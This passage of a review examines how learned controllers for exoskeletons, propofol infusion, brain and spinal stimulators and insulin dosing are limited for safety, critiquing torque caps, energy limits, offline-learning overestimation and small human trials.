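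| Body mass (kg) | Peak torque (Nm) | Torque per kg (Nm) | Energy saved, compared with motors off | Energy saved, compared with no device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.5 | 11.9 | 0.12 | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| 88.0 | 12.6 | 0.14 | 22.4% | 19.5% |
| 71.4 | 12.4 | 0.17 | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| 70.0 | 12.6 | 0.18 | 21.1% | 9.9% |
| 66.5 | 12.5 | 0.19 | 18.6% | 1.8% |
| 61.0 | 12.6 | 0.21 | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| 56.0 | 12.3 | 0.22 | 25.5% | 14.5% |
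| 53.8 | 12.2 | 0.23 | 20.3% | 11.1% |

Every participant used less energy with the exoskeleton than without it, but the saving ranged from 1.8% to 19.5%. When the researchers measured the same person twice without the device, the two results differed by 6.9% on average, so the smallest savings may not be real. Peak torque hardly varied between participants, which shows that the device produced the commanded torque consistently, but the lightest person received almost twice as much torque per kilogram of body mass as the heaviest.

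The *Nature* study's saving of 24.3% was larger than Yuan and colleagues' 9.1% partly because its device was lighter and raised energy use by only 5.4% when unpowered. Compared with wearing the unpowered device, its assistance saved about 28%, against Yuan and colleagues' 19.7%, and its peak torque was 50% higher. Yuan and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Barati and others, in which assistance of up to 11 newton-metres saved 15.2% compared with no device. That study shares no authors with the *Nature* study, so it is the closest here to an independent replication, although it used a different device and simulation method.

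Park and colleagues criticise the *Nature* study for not showing that its policy reduced effort in the simulator, not checking whether the simulated gait matched human data, and not comparing the torques in simulation with those on the real device. The missing torque comparison matters for safety because, if a policy behaves differently on hardware, passing a test in the simulator is weak evidence that it will be safe for the next wearer, even if the first wearers saved energy.

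Their own study makes that comparison in five healthy adults, at matched speeds and slopes. The correlation between simulated and measured torque averaged 0.82, with values of 0.98 uphill, 0.83 on level ground and 0.66 downhill. The typical error was 0.03 newton-metres per kilogram, about a fifth of the maximum torque. So the policy issued roughly the commands its designers expected, at least on level ground and uphill.

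Park and colleagues did not measure the wearers' energy use or muscle activity, so it is unknown whether those commands helped. In the simulator, assistance reduced average muscle activity by 1.1% on level ground and 3.4% uphill. These effects are much smaller than the simulator's errors. Its hip torques differed from human data by 0.23 newton-metres per kilogram, more than the exoskeleton's maximum of 0.16. Comparing the same model with and without assistance cancels some of that error, but nobody has shown how much.

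Li and colleagues trained their policy with a torque limit of 6 newton-metres and then 12 (Yuan and colleagues used 6 and then 25), and tested it on six able-bodied adults. Tuning raised the peak torque for every wearer, from a range of 4.5 to 5.7 newton-metres to a range of 5.4 to 10.0. The increase was 19% for one person and 90% for another, so a single strength of assistance would not have suited both.

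Li and colleagues acknowledge that delivering more mechanical power does not necessarily reduce muscle activity. In several wearers, the activity of a hamstring muscle changed differently from the simulation's prediction. They did not measure energy use. In another test, four people changed speed freely for 20 seconds, and the tuned policy resisted their movement less than a conventional controller did, taking 55% less power from the leg.

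You and Zhou used supervised learning to train the exoskeleton's network to reproduce the joint torques, up to 50 newton-metres, needed by a simulated person who had learned to walk by reinforcement learning. They then fed the network recordings of nine people walking in an unpowered exoskeleton and compared its output with the torques those people's joints had produced. On level ground, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.94 at the hip but only 0.27 to 0.61 at the knee. Nobody felt the network's torques, so the test cannot show how a person would react to them. Correlation also compares only the shape of the torque curves and ignores their size, which is what a torque cap limits.

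None of the three studies with wearers reports an injury or a fall. Only Yuan and colleagues explicitly mention safety interventions, saying that none were needed when one participant walked outdoors over ramps and stairs. Even if none of 19 people was injured, the risk of injury in such a session could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. Most of the tests lasted minutes, and the wearers could have resisted the motors if something had gone wrong.

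### What a torque cap does not prevent

A torque cap prevents a faulty policy from applying the motor's full strength, but it does not control the timing of the torque, and the effect on the leg depends heavily on timing.

Mechanical power is torque multiplied by rotation speed. In Yuan and colleagues' study, a torque of 12 newton-metres at the fastest part of the forward swing supplied about 53 watts to the wearer's leg. The same torque in the opposite direction would take that much power away from the leg just when the foot has to clear the ground.

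Two of their training variants, both of which respected the torque cap, show that such mistakes are plausible. When they skipped the fourth stage, the torque stayed at its limit for most of the stride and reversed abruptly as the foot left the ground, a jolt that they say would raise safety concerns. When they skipped the third stage and removed the exoskeleton's own reward, the policy learned to apply a slight constant torque that opposed the hip for 40% of the stride.

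Muscles often need to brake, so a rule that the motor must never oppose the joint's movement would not solve this. You and Zhou delayed their network's torques by 50 to 150 milliseconds and recalculated the power. On level ground and uphill, the delay generally increased the motor's assistance and reduced unwanted braking. Downhill, where the knee should absorb energy, the longer delays made the motor add energy late in the stance phase, while the foot was still on the ground. A delay that improves one kind of walking can therefore make another less safe without changing the peak torque.

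The cap also does not address loss of balance. In the squatting study, Luo and colleagues used force sensors under the feet to find the centre of pressure, the point where the ground's force effectively acts. When this point reaches the edge of the foot, the foot is about to tip. They gave its position to the policy as an input and rewarded the policy for keeping it well placed. The safe torque changes with the wearer's posture, so a fixed cap low enough never to tip anyone might be too low to lift them out of a squat. They tested the policy only in simulation, with a virtual person wearing the exoskeleton.

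The torque that reaches the joint also depends on how the device fits. You and Zhou assumed that motor and joint turn about the same axis, but the knee's axis shifts as it bends. If a cuff sits 30 centimetres below the knee and the motor's axis is 2 centimetres too high or too low, the torque at the knee changes by only about 7%. The greater problem is that the cuff and the leg follow different arcs, so the cuff drags along the skin or, if it cannot slide, pulls on the joint. The wearer's own movement can produce these forces with the motor off, so a torque cap cannot limit them. Yuan and colleagues dealt with alignment mechanically, by adjusting the frame for each person and adding a free hinge for sideways movement.

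### A spastic knee in simulation

Spasticity makes muscles resist more strongly the faster a joint moves. Chavarrías, Rodriguez-Cianca and Lanillos (2025), in *Adaptive Torque Control of Exoskeletons under Spasticity Conditions via Reinforcement Learning*, say that wearable robots are not currently recommended for people above grade 1+ on the modified Ashworth scale, a clinical rating that goes up to 4. The evidence therefore mostly excludes the patients who might gain most from a controller that adapts to spasms.

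Their simulation includes a knee with a shifting axis, straps that slide by up to 2 centimetres, and 11 muscles that contract when the knee moves too fast or too far. Each simulated patient has slightly different reflexes. The policy has to straighten the knee by 83 degrees with a motor that can deliver 100 newton-metres. Its reward includes a penalty when the total torque on the knee from the motor and muscles exceeds 75 newton-metres. This penalty is closer to a body-state limit than a cap on the motor alone would be, but it isn't a hard limit.

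The policy reduced peak torque on spastic knees by an average of 10.6% compared with a conventional controller, but the comparison favoured the policy because the researchers tuned the conventional controller only for the mildest spasticity. The average speeds in the table are calculated from the published distances and times.

| Spasticity level | Speed at which the reflex begins (rad/s) | Time to settle (s) | Average speed (rad/s) | Final error |
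|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 10 | 0.26 | 5.6 | Under 1° |
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 1.9 | Under 1° |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.77 | 0.38 | Under 1° |
| 3 | 0.25 | 7.94 | 0.16 | 11.5° |

At levels 2 and 3, the policy's average speed was below the threshold that triggers the reflex. At level 3 it stopped short of the target rather than force the leg straight, which the researchers reasonably count as safer. But at level 1 its average speed was almost twice the threshold, and at level 0 it straightened the knee in about a quarter of a second, much faster than in physiotherapy. A limit on joint speed would address this more directly than a lower torque cap, although it would be a body-state limit. The researchers left out the highest level because any movement could cause a harmful increase in muscle tone, and they did not test the policy on people.

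### Limiting energy as well as torque

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *ATP*, add an energy limit to an arm exoskeleton. They use reinforcement learning to train a policy that moves a simulated arm with 24 muscles. While a person wears the device, the simulated arm follows their movements, and the torques this requires become the starting point for the assistance. These torques can spike suddenly, so an optimiser searches for a smoother version within permitted ranges of torque and change in torque, both of which are command limits.

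The optimiser also minimises an anomaly score from a network trained on data from healthy people moving the exoskeleton freely. A high score means the interaction looks unusual, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign of discomfort. Unlike torque, which must stay within set ranges, the score has no limit.

The second protection is passivity. A device is passive if the energy it gives out never exceeds what it started with plus what it has received. In the form that Chen and colleagues prove,

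rate of change of stored energy ≤ joint speed × interaction torque,

where the right-hand side is the power that the wearer puts in. This rules out oscillations that grow because the motor keeps adding energy, even when each individual torque is small.

The controller keeps account of energy in two virtual tanks. The first fills when the torque controller absorbs energy and drains when it adds energy, and the second does the same for errors in the estimated joint speed. When the first tank is nearly empty, the software multiplies the part of the command that would add energy by

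α = ½ × [1 − cos(π(*H* − *L*)/δ)],

where *H* is the energy in the tank, *L* its lower limit and δ the width of the range over which assistance fades. At *L* + δ, α is 1 and the controller works normally. Halfway down it is 0.5, and at *L* it is 0, so the device stops trying to deliver the desired torque until the tank refills. The gradual fade avoids a sudden loss of support.

Energy limits conflict with assistance, which consists largely of adding energy to the limb. Yuan and colleagues' exoskeleton supplied an average of 18 watts to each leg and took back 0.3 watts. A tank of 20 joules, refilled only by what the leg returned, would be empty after about 1.1 seconds. A larger tank would allow more assistance, but the device could also release more energy by mistake. Twenty joules is about the energy of a 2-kilogram weight falling one metre, and passivity alone does not prevent the device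 from releasing it all at once, so the device also needs the limits on torque and rate.

The proof assumes that the error in the estimated friction stays below a known bound, that the equations describe the exoskeleton correctly, and that the designer has chosen large enough gains. It covers the device's energy but not the wearer's. If a spasm drives the arm against the motor, the controller can absorb that energy and refill the tank with it as readily as with energy from a deliberate movement, and the device may later return it to the arm.

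In Chen and colleagues' test, five people wore the device while sensors recorded their muscle activity. During one multi-joint task, activity in the main target muscles fell by up to 48% compared with moving without the exoskeleton. Although this is the best case, it shows that an exoskeleton can still provide useful assistance under an energy limit.

### Why the results may not carry over to patients

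All 19 people who wore exoskeletons running the three leg policies were healthy or able-bodied. Stroke, spasticity and paralysis appear in these studies only as reasons for the research or as simulated conditions.

The reward may suit healthy people better than patients. Yuan and colleagues' policy learned to push the hip in the direction it is already moving, and its inputs cover only the last few hundredths of a second of hip movement. In a healthy walker, that is usually the intended direction. In a patient having a spasm, or anyone who trips, the policy could push the leg further the wrong way. Even in healthy adults, it increased the hip's range of movement from 44 to 62 degrees. Yuan and colleagues did not record how the knees and ankles accommodated this, and someone with a stiff or painful hip might need a separate limit on hip angle.

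Park and colleagues argue that a policy trained to imitate recordings of healthy walking may be less flexible for someone who has to walk differently. They propose building the patient's nervous and muscular impairments into the simulator. That would make the simulated body more like the patient's, but the designer would still have to estimate those impairments, and spasticity can change within a session.

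Healthy wearers also protect themselves in ways that no paper lists among its safety measures. They can overpower a hip torque of 12 newton-metres, catch themselves after a bad step and say at once that something feels wrong. A patient with a weak leg or reduced sensation may be unable to do any of this. For a first trial on patients, a designer could measure how much torque the weaker leg can resist, cap the exoskeleton's torque below that, limit joint speed and angle, and add a harness to prevent falls.

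## Stimulation and drug policies trained elsewhere and then tried on people

Researchers trained drug and stimulation policies mainly on simulated patients or records of earlier treatment, then tested them on people. A volunteer under anaesthesia cannot resist a faulty pump the way the healthy exoskeleton wearers in the last section could resist a faulty motor, so the tests depend on command limits and on clinicians standing by.

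### Fifteen volunteers and one simulated man

In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) used a learned policy to sedate 15 healthy volunteers in an operating room at Stanford University. A pump sent propofol, a sedative, into a vein. A monitor converted brain activity recorded from the scalp into the bispectral index, which runs from 0 (no electrical activity) to 100 (normal wakefulness). Every five seconds, the policy received the gap between the index and a target, and the recent change in that gap, and picked one of 15 infusion rates from 0 to 6 millilitres per minute. The reward was the negative of the gap's size.

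The policy learned on a simulated man aged 21 who weighed 75 kilograms. The researchers varied only one property of his body, the speed at which propofol reached his brain, by up to 25% either way. Training took 50 million episodes of 83 minutes, or about 7,900 years of simulated anaesthesia. The researchers then froze the policy, tested it on 1,000 simulated patients who differed in build, age and response to the drug, and connected it to the volunteers. They preferred a fixed policy partly because it made ethics approval easier to get.

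Each volunteer spent about half an hour at a target of 40 and half an hour at the lighter target of 60, with an electrical stimulus to the thigh to imitate surgery. Based on the figures for individual volunteers, the index stayed within 5 points of the target for a median of 89% of the time at 60, but only 67% at 40. Over both targets, the median was 76%, compared with 82% in simulation and a goal of 80%. The paper's summary gives 85.5% instead, with no explanation for the difference.

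The volunteers often responded more strongly or more weakly than the drug model predicted. Feedback corrected much of this, because the policy kept infusing until the gap closed, however much drug that took. But the volunteers were healthy and aged 18 to 26, so they resembled the simulated man far more than most surgical patients do.

Every volunteer had the same hard command limit of 60 milligrams per minute. The lightest weighed 50 kilograms and the heaviest 84, so the limit allowed the lightest 68% more drug per kilogram than the heaviest. Moore and colleagues describe no cap on the total dose. In earlier research that they cite, propofol took an average of 2.7 minutes to reach its peak effect, and in that time a pump at the top rate would deliver another 160 milligrams. The policy could stop the infusion but could not remove drug already given. Propofol can also depress breathing and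 blood pressure, but neither was in the policy's inputs or reward. The clinical team monitored vital signs and was responsible for enforcing those body-state limits.

The clinicians did have to step in. In five of the eight volunteers who went from the deeper target to the lighter one, the index stayed low after the policy stopped the infusion. In one, it was still near 40 ten minutes later. The team suspected natural sleep, and the volunteer woke immediately when a clinician spoke to them and shook their shoulder.

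Here the policy withheld propofol, but giving too much would be more dangerous. Activity in the facial muscles can raise the index, and the policy would respond to the falsely high reading by giving more propofol. The software also predicted the index from the doses it had given, and in the sleeping volunteer this prediction had climbed towards waking levels. A safety filter could call a clinician when the prediction and the measurement diverge, but they also diverged in volunteers who were not asleep, so false alarms would be common.

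The paper doesn't list adverse events, but it mentions a volunteer with a cold who coughed hard at the deeper target and a session cut short because someone had set up the syringe pump wrongly after a refill. Software limits depend on correct pump settings, since a wrongly set pump may not deliver the rate it receives. Moore and colleagues say the policy could not reliably manage a long loss of the brain signal, so they consider it unready for general clinical use without a larger system around it.

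### Overestimating commands that are absent from the records

Moore and colleagues trained their program in a simulator, where it could try any infusion rate. The policy's table had a million entries for each rate, and training included enough trials to average more than 3,000 per entry. Offline reinforcement learning, by contrast, can use only data from commands that somebody has already sent.

An offline learner usually trains a network to predict the total reward that follows a command *a* in a state *s*. It repeatedly moves the prediction towards

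*r* + γ × predicted value of (*s*′, π(*s*′)),

where *r* is the recorded reward, *s*′ the next recorded state, π(*s*′) the command the new policy would choose there, and γ a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The records contain *r* and *s*′, but they may contain nothing like π(*s*′). For that command, the network has to guess.

The policy then selects the actions with the highest predictions. Suppose five unrecorded amplitudes would each earn a reward of −0.5, and the network's predictions for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the five predictions will average about −0.27, which is above the −0.3 that full amplitude reliably earns under Gao and colleagues' reward. The formula also carries errors from each step to the one before. If each step adds an overestimate of 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the total overestimate approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.9),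 or 1.

Errors can be systematic. A patient's records might contain only amplitudes from 60% to 100% of the clinical setting, with beta activity low throughout. A network could easily predict that beta activity would stay low at 30% too, for a reward of −0.09. If it climbs instead, the reward is −1.09. A learner that could explore would send the command, measure the bad result and lower its prediction, but an offline learner gets no correction until a patient receives the command.

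The recorded range is therefore an implicit limit, because there is no evidence that commands outside it are safe or useful, but it restricts the policy only if someone enforces it. Gao and colleagues set a minimum for the random amplitudes they used to gather data, but they defined the policy's output to allow anything from zero to the full clinical setting. They also recorded short sessions with the stimulator off, so the early records covered zero and amplitudes above the minimum, but nothing in between.

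A designer can turn the recorded range into a command limit by restricting the policy's output to that range. Another option is conservative Q-learning, which lowers the predicted value of commands that are rare in the records. The policy can still issue unrecorded commands, so this method does not provide a hard limit. Gao and colleagues mention it but chose an ordinary learner because they expected faster convergence.

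The records also have to cover combinations of state and command. If a patient received 60% amplitude only in the hour after a dose of levodopa, the records contain little information about the effects of 60% when the drug has worn off. A filter that checked only the overall range of amplitudes would still allow the command.

### Records from another patient

Gao and colleagues' four participants differed in ways that could make a policy trained on one person's records unsuitable for another. The first had tremor only in episodes. In the second and third, pronounced tremor returned within seconds of low stimulation. In the fourth, one way of connecting the left electrode could cause involuntary neck movements, so clinicians used a different configuration.

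Pooling the records would not necessarily help. Under Gao and colleagues' reward function, halving the amplitude gains 0.15 per cycle, so it is worthwhile only if beta activity crosses the threshold in fewer than 15 cycles out of 100. Suppose this happens in 2 cycles out of 100 for three patients and in 25 for a fourth. With equal amounts of data from each, the pooled rate is about 8, and a policy that cannot tell the patients apart would halve the amplitude for all four. The fourth patient's average reward would then be −0.40 per cycle instead of −0.30. The policy might not be able to tell the patients apart from its input, which is ten readings of beta activity.

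More patients and better inputs reduce this problem. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used hospital records covering 12,981 people and 119,941 days of treatment, including blood tests, other medicines and each person's earlier responses to insulin. The model's predictions improved with more days of a patient's history. The results still provide little evidence about how it would perform for people unlike those in the records, such as patients at home.

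### Evaluating a policy on another policy's data

Before a new policy treats anyone, its designers can estimate from the records how well it would have done, a procedure called off-policy evaluation. A classic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded sequences that the new policy would have been likely to produce. If π(*a*|*s*) is the new policy's probability of choosing a command and μ(*a*|*s*) the probability under whoever made the records, the weight of a sequence is

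*w* = ∏ₜ π(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ) / μ(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ).

The estimate is the average, across sequences, of total reward multiplied by weight. Wang and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which divides the total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sequences. This reduces the estimate's variance but introduces some bias.

Fewer records match a policy throughout as sequences get longer. Wang and colleagues divided a day into seven steps. If a policy always gives one particular dose at each step, and clinicians gave that same dose half the time, only one day in 128 would match the policy throughout, or about 940 of the 119,941 recorded days. Over a week, one sequence in 560 trillion would match. If clinicians never gave a certain dose in a certain state, μ is zero there, and no number of records can show what that dose would have done.

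The method also assumes that the records include whatever influenced both the dose and the outcome. If doctors gave less insulin to patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, the comparison between doses would be biased. Wang and colleagues found that glucose control was best in patients whose actual doses were close to the policy's recommendations. That could mean the recommendations were good, or that stable patients were easier to treat and to predict. The random amplitudes in Gao and colleagues' study avoid this problem because the patient's condition did not influence them.

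A five-minute session in that study contains 150 decisions, far too many for exact matches. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on each patient's records and ran new policies inside it. The model predicted beta activity and three results from the end of each session: how fast the patient could open and close a hand, the share of time with tremor, and the patient's rating out of ten. The training reward left out all three, so the evaluation could give a low score to a policy that lowered beta activity but left the patient feeling worse.

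They tested the method on six policies per patient by comparing its estimates with what happened in the clinic. It generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling or a more recent variant. A good ranking helps to decide which policies to try in a short visit, but it does not show that the top policy is safe. An average over simulated sessions can hide a brief failure, and a model trained on the same records as the policy has the same gaps.

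### Four people with brain stimulators

Gao and colleagues trained their policies between visits and ran them only in supervised sessions. They capped the amplitude at each patient's ordinary setting, so an overconfident policy could give too little stimulation but never a higher amplitude than the patient already tolerated in daily life.

The learned policies used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy than constant stimulation. Most comparisons of beta activity, hand movement, tremor and patients' ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the treatment was no worse. The data are too limited to support that conclusion, because each patient spent between 80 and 182 minutes on each version of the learned controller, and a test that short could easily miss a moderate loss of benefit. To show that a treatment is no worse, researchers have to state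 in advance how large a loss would matter and then rule out a loss of that size.

The paper does not list adverse events, but tremor came back at low amplitudes in two participants, a kind of harm the ceiling could not prevent. The tremor was quickly reversible, which makes errors less dangerous here than in a test with insulin or propofol. The trial cannot show how a policy performs over a whole day at home, and the equipment was not built for that. With the learned policies running, either the tablet or the implant ran out of battery in less than four hours.

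### Insulin in hospital and at home

Wang and colleagues trained a model on hospital records to predict patients' glucose, then used that model as a simulator to train a policy. The training also rewarded doses close to those clinicians had given. This directly counters overestimation by pulling the policy back towards doses that the records contain. It constrains doses only on average, so it is a soft limit.

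The glucose model's average error was 2.1 millimoles per litre at the hospitals used for development and 2.3 elsewhere. If it predicts 6.0 and is too high by the average amount, the true value is just under 3.9, the bottom of the target range. The policy planned its doses using predictions with errors this large, which is a good reason to keep those doses near established practice.

The researchers then compared the policy with 15 physicians on 40 past cases, using an expert panel's doses as the standard. The policy's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior ones. This test measures agreement with experts, so a dose better than the panel's would count as an error.

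In the trial, the system guided treatment for 16 patients with type 2 diabetes. Their mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and none had severe hypoglycaemia or high glucose with ketosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. The trial had no control group, and patients in hospital often improve as staff adjust their insulin and meals, so the fall cannot be credited to the policy alone. With no such event in 16 people, the true risk could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

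Differences between people are a bigger problem for insulin advice at home. People with type 1 diabetes need more insulin for fatty meals and less when they exercise after a meal, but the size of the adjustment varies from person to person. In *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*, Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024) proposed a system to personalise this adjustment. Their approach is closer to learning on the patient than to Moore and colleagues' frozen policy.

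Syfrah's *NCT05041621* reproduces a registry entry for what appears to be the same trial, with a target of 15 participants who injected insulin several times a day. An app collected their doses, meals, glucose readings and exercise, and the algorithm adjusted its recommendations. Because users inject the insulin themselves, they make the final safety check. They can refuse a dose that looks wrong, but the app can cap only its recommendations and can't stop a tired or confused user from injecting more. The review *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* classes such systems as emerging research tools, not established parts of routine care.

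### Who set the limits

The trials drew their limits from different places, and the source of a limit affects how well it fits the patient.

| Trial | Limit | Set by | Fitted to the patient? | Hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Infusion of at most 60 mg/min | Researchers, in the policy's menu of rates | No | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | Amplitude no higher than in ordinary treatment | Clinicians | Yes | Yes |
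| Gao and colleagues | Floor under the random amplitudes | Researchers | Yes | Yes, but only for the random controller |
| Wang and colleagues | Doses close to clinicians' | Training algorithm | Partly, through the patient's records | No |

The clinicians' ceiling in the brain stimulation trial gave the best protection against excessive commands, because it came from the patient's own treatment and applied to every pulse. A comparable limit for propofol would have to depend on body weight and on how much drug the patient had already received, since lowering the maximum rate would not be enough. An anaesthetist would still have to watch breathing and blood pressure.

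Neither the propofol paper nor the brain stimulation paper describes a limit inside the pump or the implant. The hardware probably had its own limits, but a maximum meant for all users would be far above what a sensitive patient tolerates. In both trials a computer outside the device calculated the command, so an error in that software could have bypassed the limits in the table. A designer could guard against this by storing the clinician's ceiling in the device, where the policy cannot change it.

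None of these trials used electrical stimulation to move a limb. If a policy did, muscle fatigue would make the recorded range unreliable, because a current recorded only late in sessions, when the muscle was tired, could be too strong for a rested muscle. The designer would have to keep separate ranges for fresh and tired muscle, and begin each session with the lower range, for fresh muscle.

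## Experiments in which the controller learned on a living body

Most of the policies in the last section had finished training before they were used to treat anyone. A few research groups have let a program explore directly on an animal or a patient, so the limit had to hold while the program still had little data from that body. Nearly all of these programs used Bayesian optimisation to look for one good fixed setting. Some researchers set a safe range in advance, others found a patient's limit by exceeding it, and others had the program estimate the limit.

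### A range fixed in advance

In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues (2025) searched for the current that made each rat respond fastest in a task with changing rules. Under one rule, the rat earned a food pellet by poking its nose into a lit port. Under the other, it had to choose a particular side and ignore the light. An electrode in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, delivered the current in pulses. After each trial, the optimization program added the reaction time to its model and chose the next current, usually within a second. Each rat completed 775 trials, 155 a day for five days.

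The only limit was a command limit of 0 to 350 microamperes. Each phase lasted 50 microseconds, so the charge per phase could not exceed 17.5 nanocoulombs. The program had no model of safety and could choose any current in the range from the first trial. That was reasonable because the group had settled on 300 microamperes as its standard current after months of manual tests on many rats. The maximum was only 17% above that. Researchers who stimulate a new part of the brain have no such experience.

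The search found a current above zero for all six rats in the results (there are seven in the methods section). In later sessions, these individual settings shortened reaction times by at least 52 milliseconds compared with no stimulation, but the standard 300 microamperes did about as well. The main gain was speed, since the program needed five days per rat instead of months of manual testing. In control sessions, the researchers spread the currents evenly across the range, without any learning, and found similar best currents more slowly.

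Several rats responded fastest near the top of the range of currents. This could have been a problem because the program used the boundary-avoiding kernel that Dastin-van Rijn and Widge had tested in simulations, which leaves nothing to learn at the edges. The researchers therefore added an S-shaped baseline curve to the model so that the program could still find a best current at the edge.

The reward measured only reaction time. In most of the rats, the current that gave the fastest responses slightly lowered accuracy and lengthened the pause before the rat started a trial. For most rats, a current with a slightly smaller effect on reaction time improved all three measures. The loss of accuracy didn't count as a violation because the study set no threshold for it.

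A reward can also conflict directly with a body-state limit. *Gaussian-process-based Bayesian optimization for neurostimulation interventions in rats* (Choinière, Guay-Hottin et al., 2024) describes a search for the motor cortex stimulation setting that produces the largest response in a target muscle. With this reward, a program used on a patient would search for the strongest contraction it could cause. The permitted stimulation range would have to be low enough for even that contraction to be harmless.

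### A limit found by going past it

In *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease*, Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021) tuned the pulse frequency for two people whose main symptoms were stiffness and slowness. They kept the amplitude, pulse duration and contacts at each patient's clinical settings, so exploration couldn't raise the charge per phase. They measured stiffness using a motor that turned a handle in the patient's hand back and forth while a sensor recorded how strongly the forearm resisted.

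On the first visit, the researchers tested frequencies from 10 to 185 pulses per second in steps of 5, in shuffled order, without a learning algorithm. If a frequency caused uncomfortable side effects, they stopped it and tested nothing higher. One patient could not tolerate frequencies above 155. The list contains six higher frequencies, so finding his limit took between one and six uncomfortable trials, depending on the order. Testing in ascending order would have caused only one, but fatigue would have built up as the frequency rose and could have distorted the results.

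The program began choosing frequencies on the second visit, 4.5 months later for one patient and 9 months later for the other. It started from measurements at 30, 80, 90 and 140 pulses per second and chose eight more within the bounds from the first visit. Each measurement took about five minutes, mostly spent waiting for the stimulation to take effect. A specialist entered every frequency by hand, watched for side effects and could stop the stimulation. The paper mentions no stopped trials on this visit, which is reassuring because the bounds were months old and one patient's stiffness had worsened in the meantime.

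The program chose 155 pulses per second for the first patient and 185 for the second, each the highest frequency it was allowed to use. Exhaustive testing at the first visit had given the same answers with 30 and 36 frequencies, while the program needed 12 measurements. Evenly spaced frequencies would have done about as well, so the study shows that the method is feasible more than that it is efficient.

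After each change, the researchers asked the patients which of the last two settings felt better, considering both symptoms and side effects. Their answers suggested that the first patient preferred about 70 pulses per second and the second 89, less than half the frequencies the program chose. These lower frequencies still gave around 80% of the greatest reduction in stiffness. At home, a controller that used only the stiffness reward would have kept the first patient at the edge of what he could tolerate, while staying within its limit.

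### Letting the program find the limit

The clearest test of a learned limit was done in rats. It builds on research into an epilepsy treatment that stimulates the hippocampus through many small electrodes in turn. The treatment had reduced seizures in rats, but *Characterizing the memory deficits from asynchronous distributed hippocampal stimulation* (Ghetiya, 2019) reports that stimulation at both 2 and 4 volts impaired memory. Ghetiya also cites research by Lacruz and colleagues in which stimulating the hippocampus on both sides of the brain cut people's total memory scores by 57%.

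The memory test relies on rats' preference for novelty, which leads a rat with normal memory to spend more time exploring an object that has moved than one that has not. Ghetiya's program searched for the voltages that gave the best and the worst memory, with no safety constraint, and the rats' responses differed considerably. Searching for the voltages that impair memory most is a useful way to map harm in a rat, but nobody could justify it in a patient.

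Cole, Connolly and colleagues (2024) then built an algorithm that learns each animal's limit, described in *SAFE-OPT*. (It is not the SafeOpt algorithm described earlier.) They built a simulator from a first group of rats' data, used it to choose the best version of the algorithm, and compared that version with ordinary, unconstrained Bayesian optimisation in new rats. *SAFE-OPT* reports that the algorithm found a high amplitude that did not harm memory, needed about as many trials as the unconstrained search, and never chose an amplitude above the rat's own safety threshold.

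This is stronger evidence than a single successful run, because the researchers also tested an unconstrained search. But memory scores are noisy, so each rat's threshold is an estimate. The algorithm's safety also depended partly on data from the first group of rats, whose memory the researchers had impaired to learn how to recognize harm. A version for patients would need similar data, and rats may not be a good guide to the human threshold.

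*Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* compared preset and learned limits in people. Its program tuned the stimulators of nine people with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor, using a smartwatch to measure their tremor. The search took an average of 15.1 settings when a clinician set the maximum safe amplitude, and 17.7 when the program had to find the tolerable range itself. The number also varied much more without a preset limit (±4.9, against ±0.7). The best settings suppressed tremor about as well as the ones clinicians had chosen earlier.

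The researchers conclude that fully automated programming is efficient and safe, but 15 patients are too few to establish safety. A watch can measure tremor but can't detect slurred speech or a drop in mood, so someone still has to notice these effects and report them to the program.

### Two patients with spinal stimulators

The longest human searches involved people with spinal cord injuries. Sui and colleagues used StageOpt to help a patient with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) grip. The patient completed 564 trials over ten weeks. In each trial, StageOpt chose a pattern of active contacts on a 32-channel electrode, and the researchers tested different frequencies and amplitudes for that pattern within a narrow range. The learned limit therefore applied to the pattern, while the narrow range was a command limit on stimulation strength.

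StageOpt tried no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, far fewer than in the theorem's worst case. This is hard to check because a search also stops expanding when its model is too cautious. The only direct way to rule that out is to test patterns outside the region it had reached, which is not allowed under the safety limit.

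After about 400 trials, the program's patterns gave better results than the physicians' best choice. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since the patient had by then spent weeks doing gripping exercises. The paper doesn't report retesting the physicians' pattern at the end, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from better stimulation rather than a stronger or more skilled hand.

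Wei and colleagues used HdSafeBO on a patient with paraplegia, whose legs were paralysed. They wanted to activate one leg muscle at a time. For each muscle they calculated a selectivity score,

selectivity = target muscle's response / (1 + sum of the other muscles' responses),

with every response measured on a common scale. If the target responds at 0.6 and the others add up to 0.5, the score is 0.6/1.5, or 0.4. The score rises when the target contracts more strongly or the other muscles contract less.

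The starting data came from 132 trials of patterns that therapists commonly use. Over the next month the patient completed 504 more trials, with the program choosing the pattern in 441 and therapists in 63. The researchers kept the number of positive and negative contacts within the usual clinical range. In each trial, the patient sat relaxed in a wheelchair and received pulses for 800 milliseconds at 10 per second. The patient and the therapists then rated how safe the trial had been, and the program used the rating to choose the next pattern.

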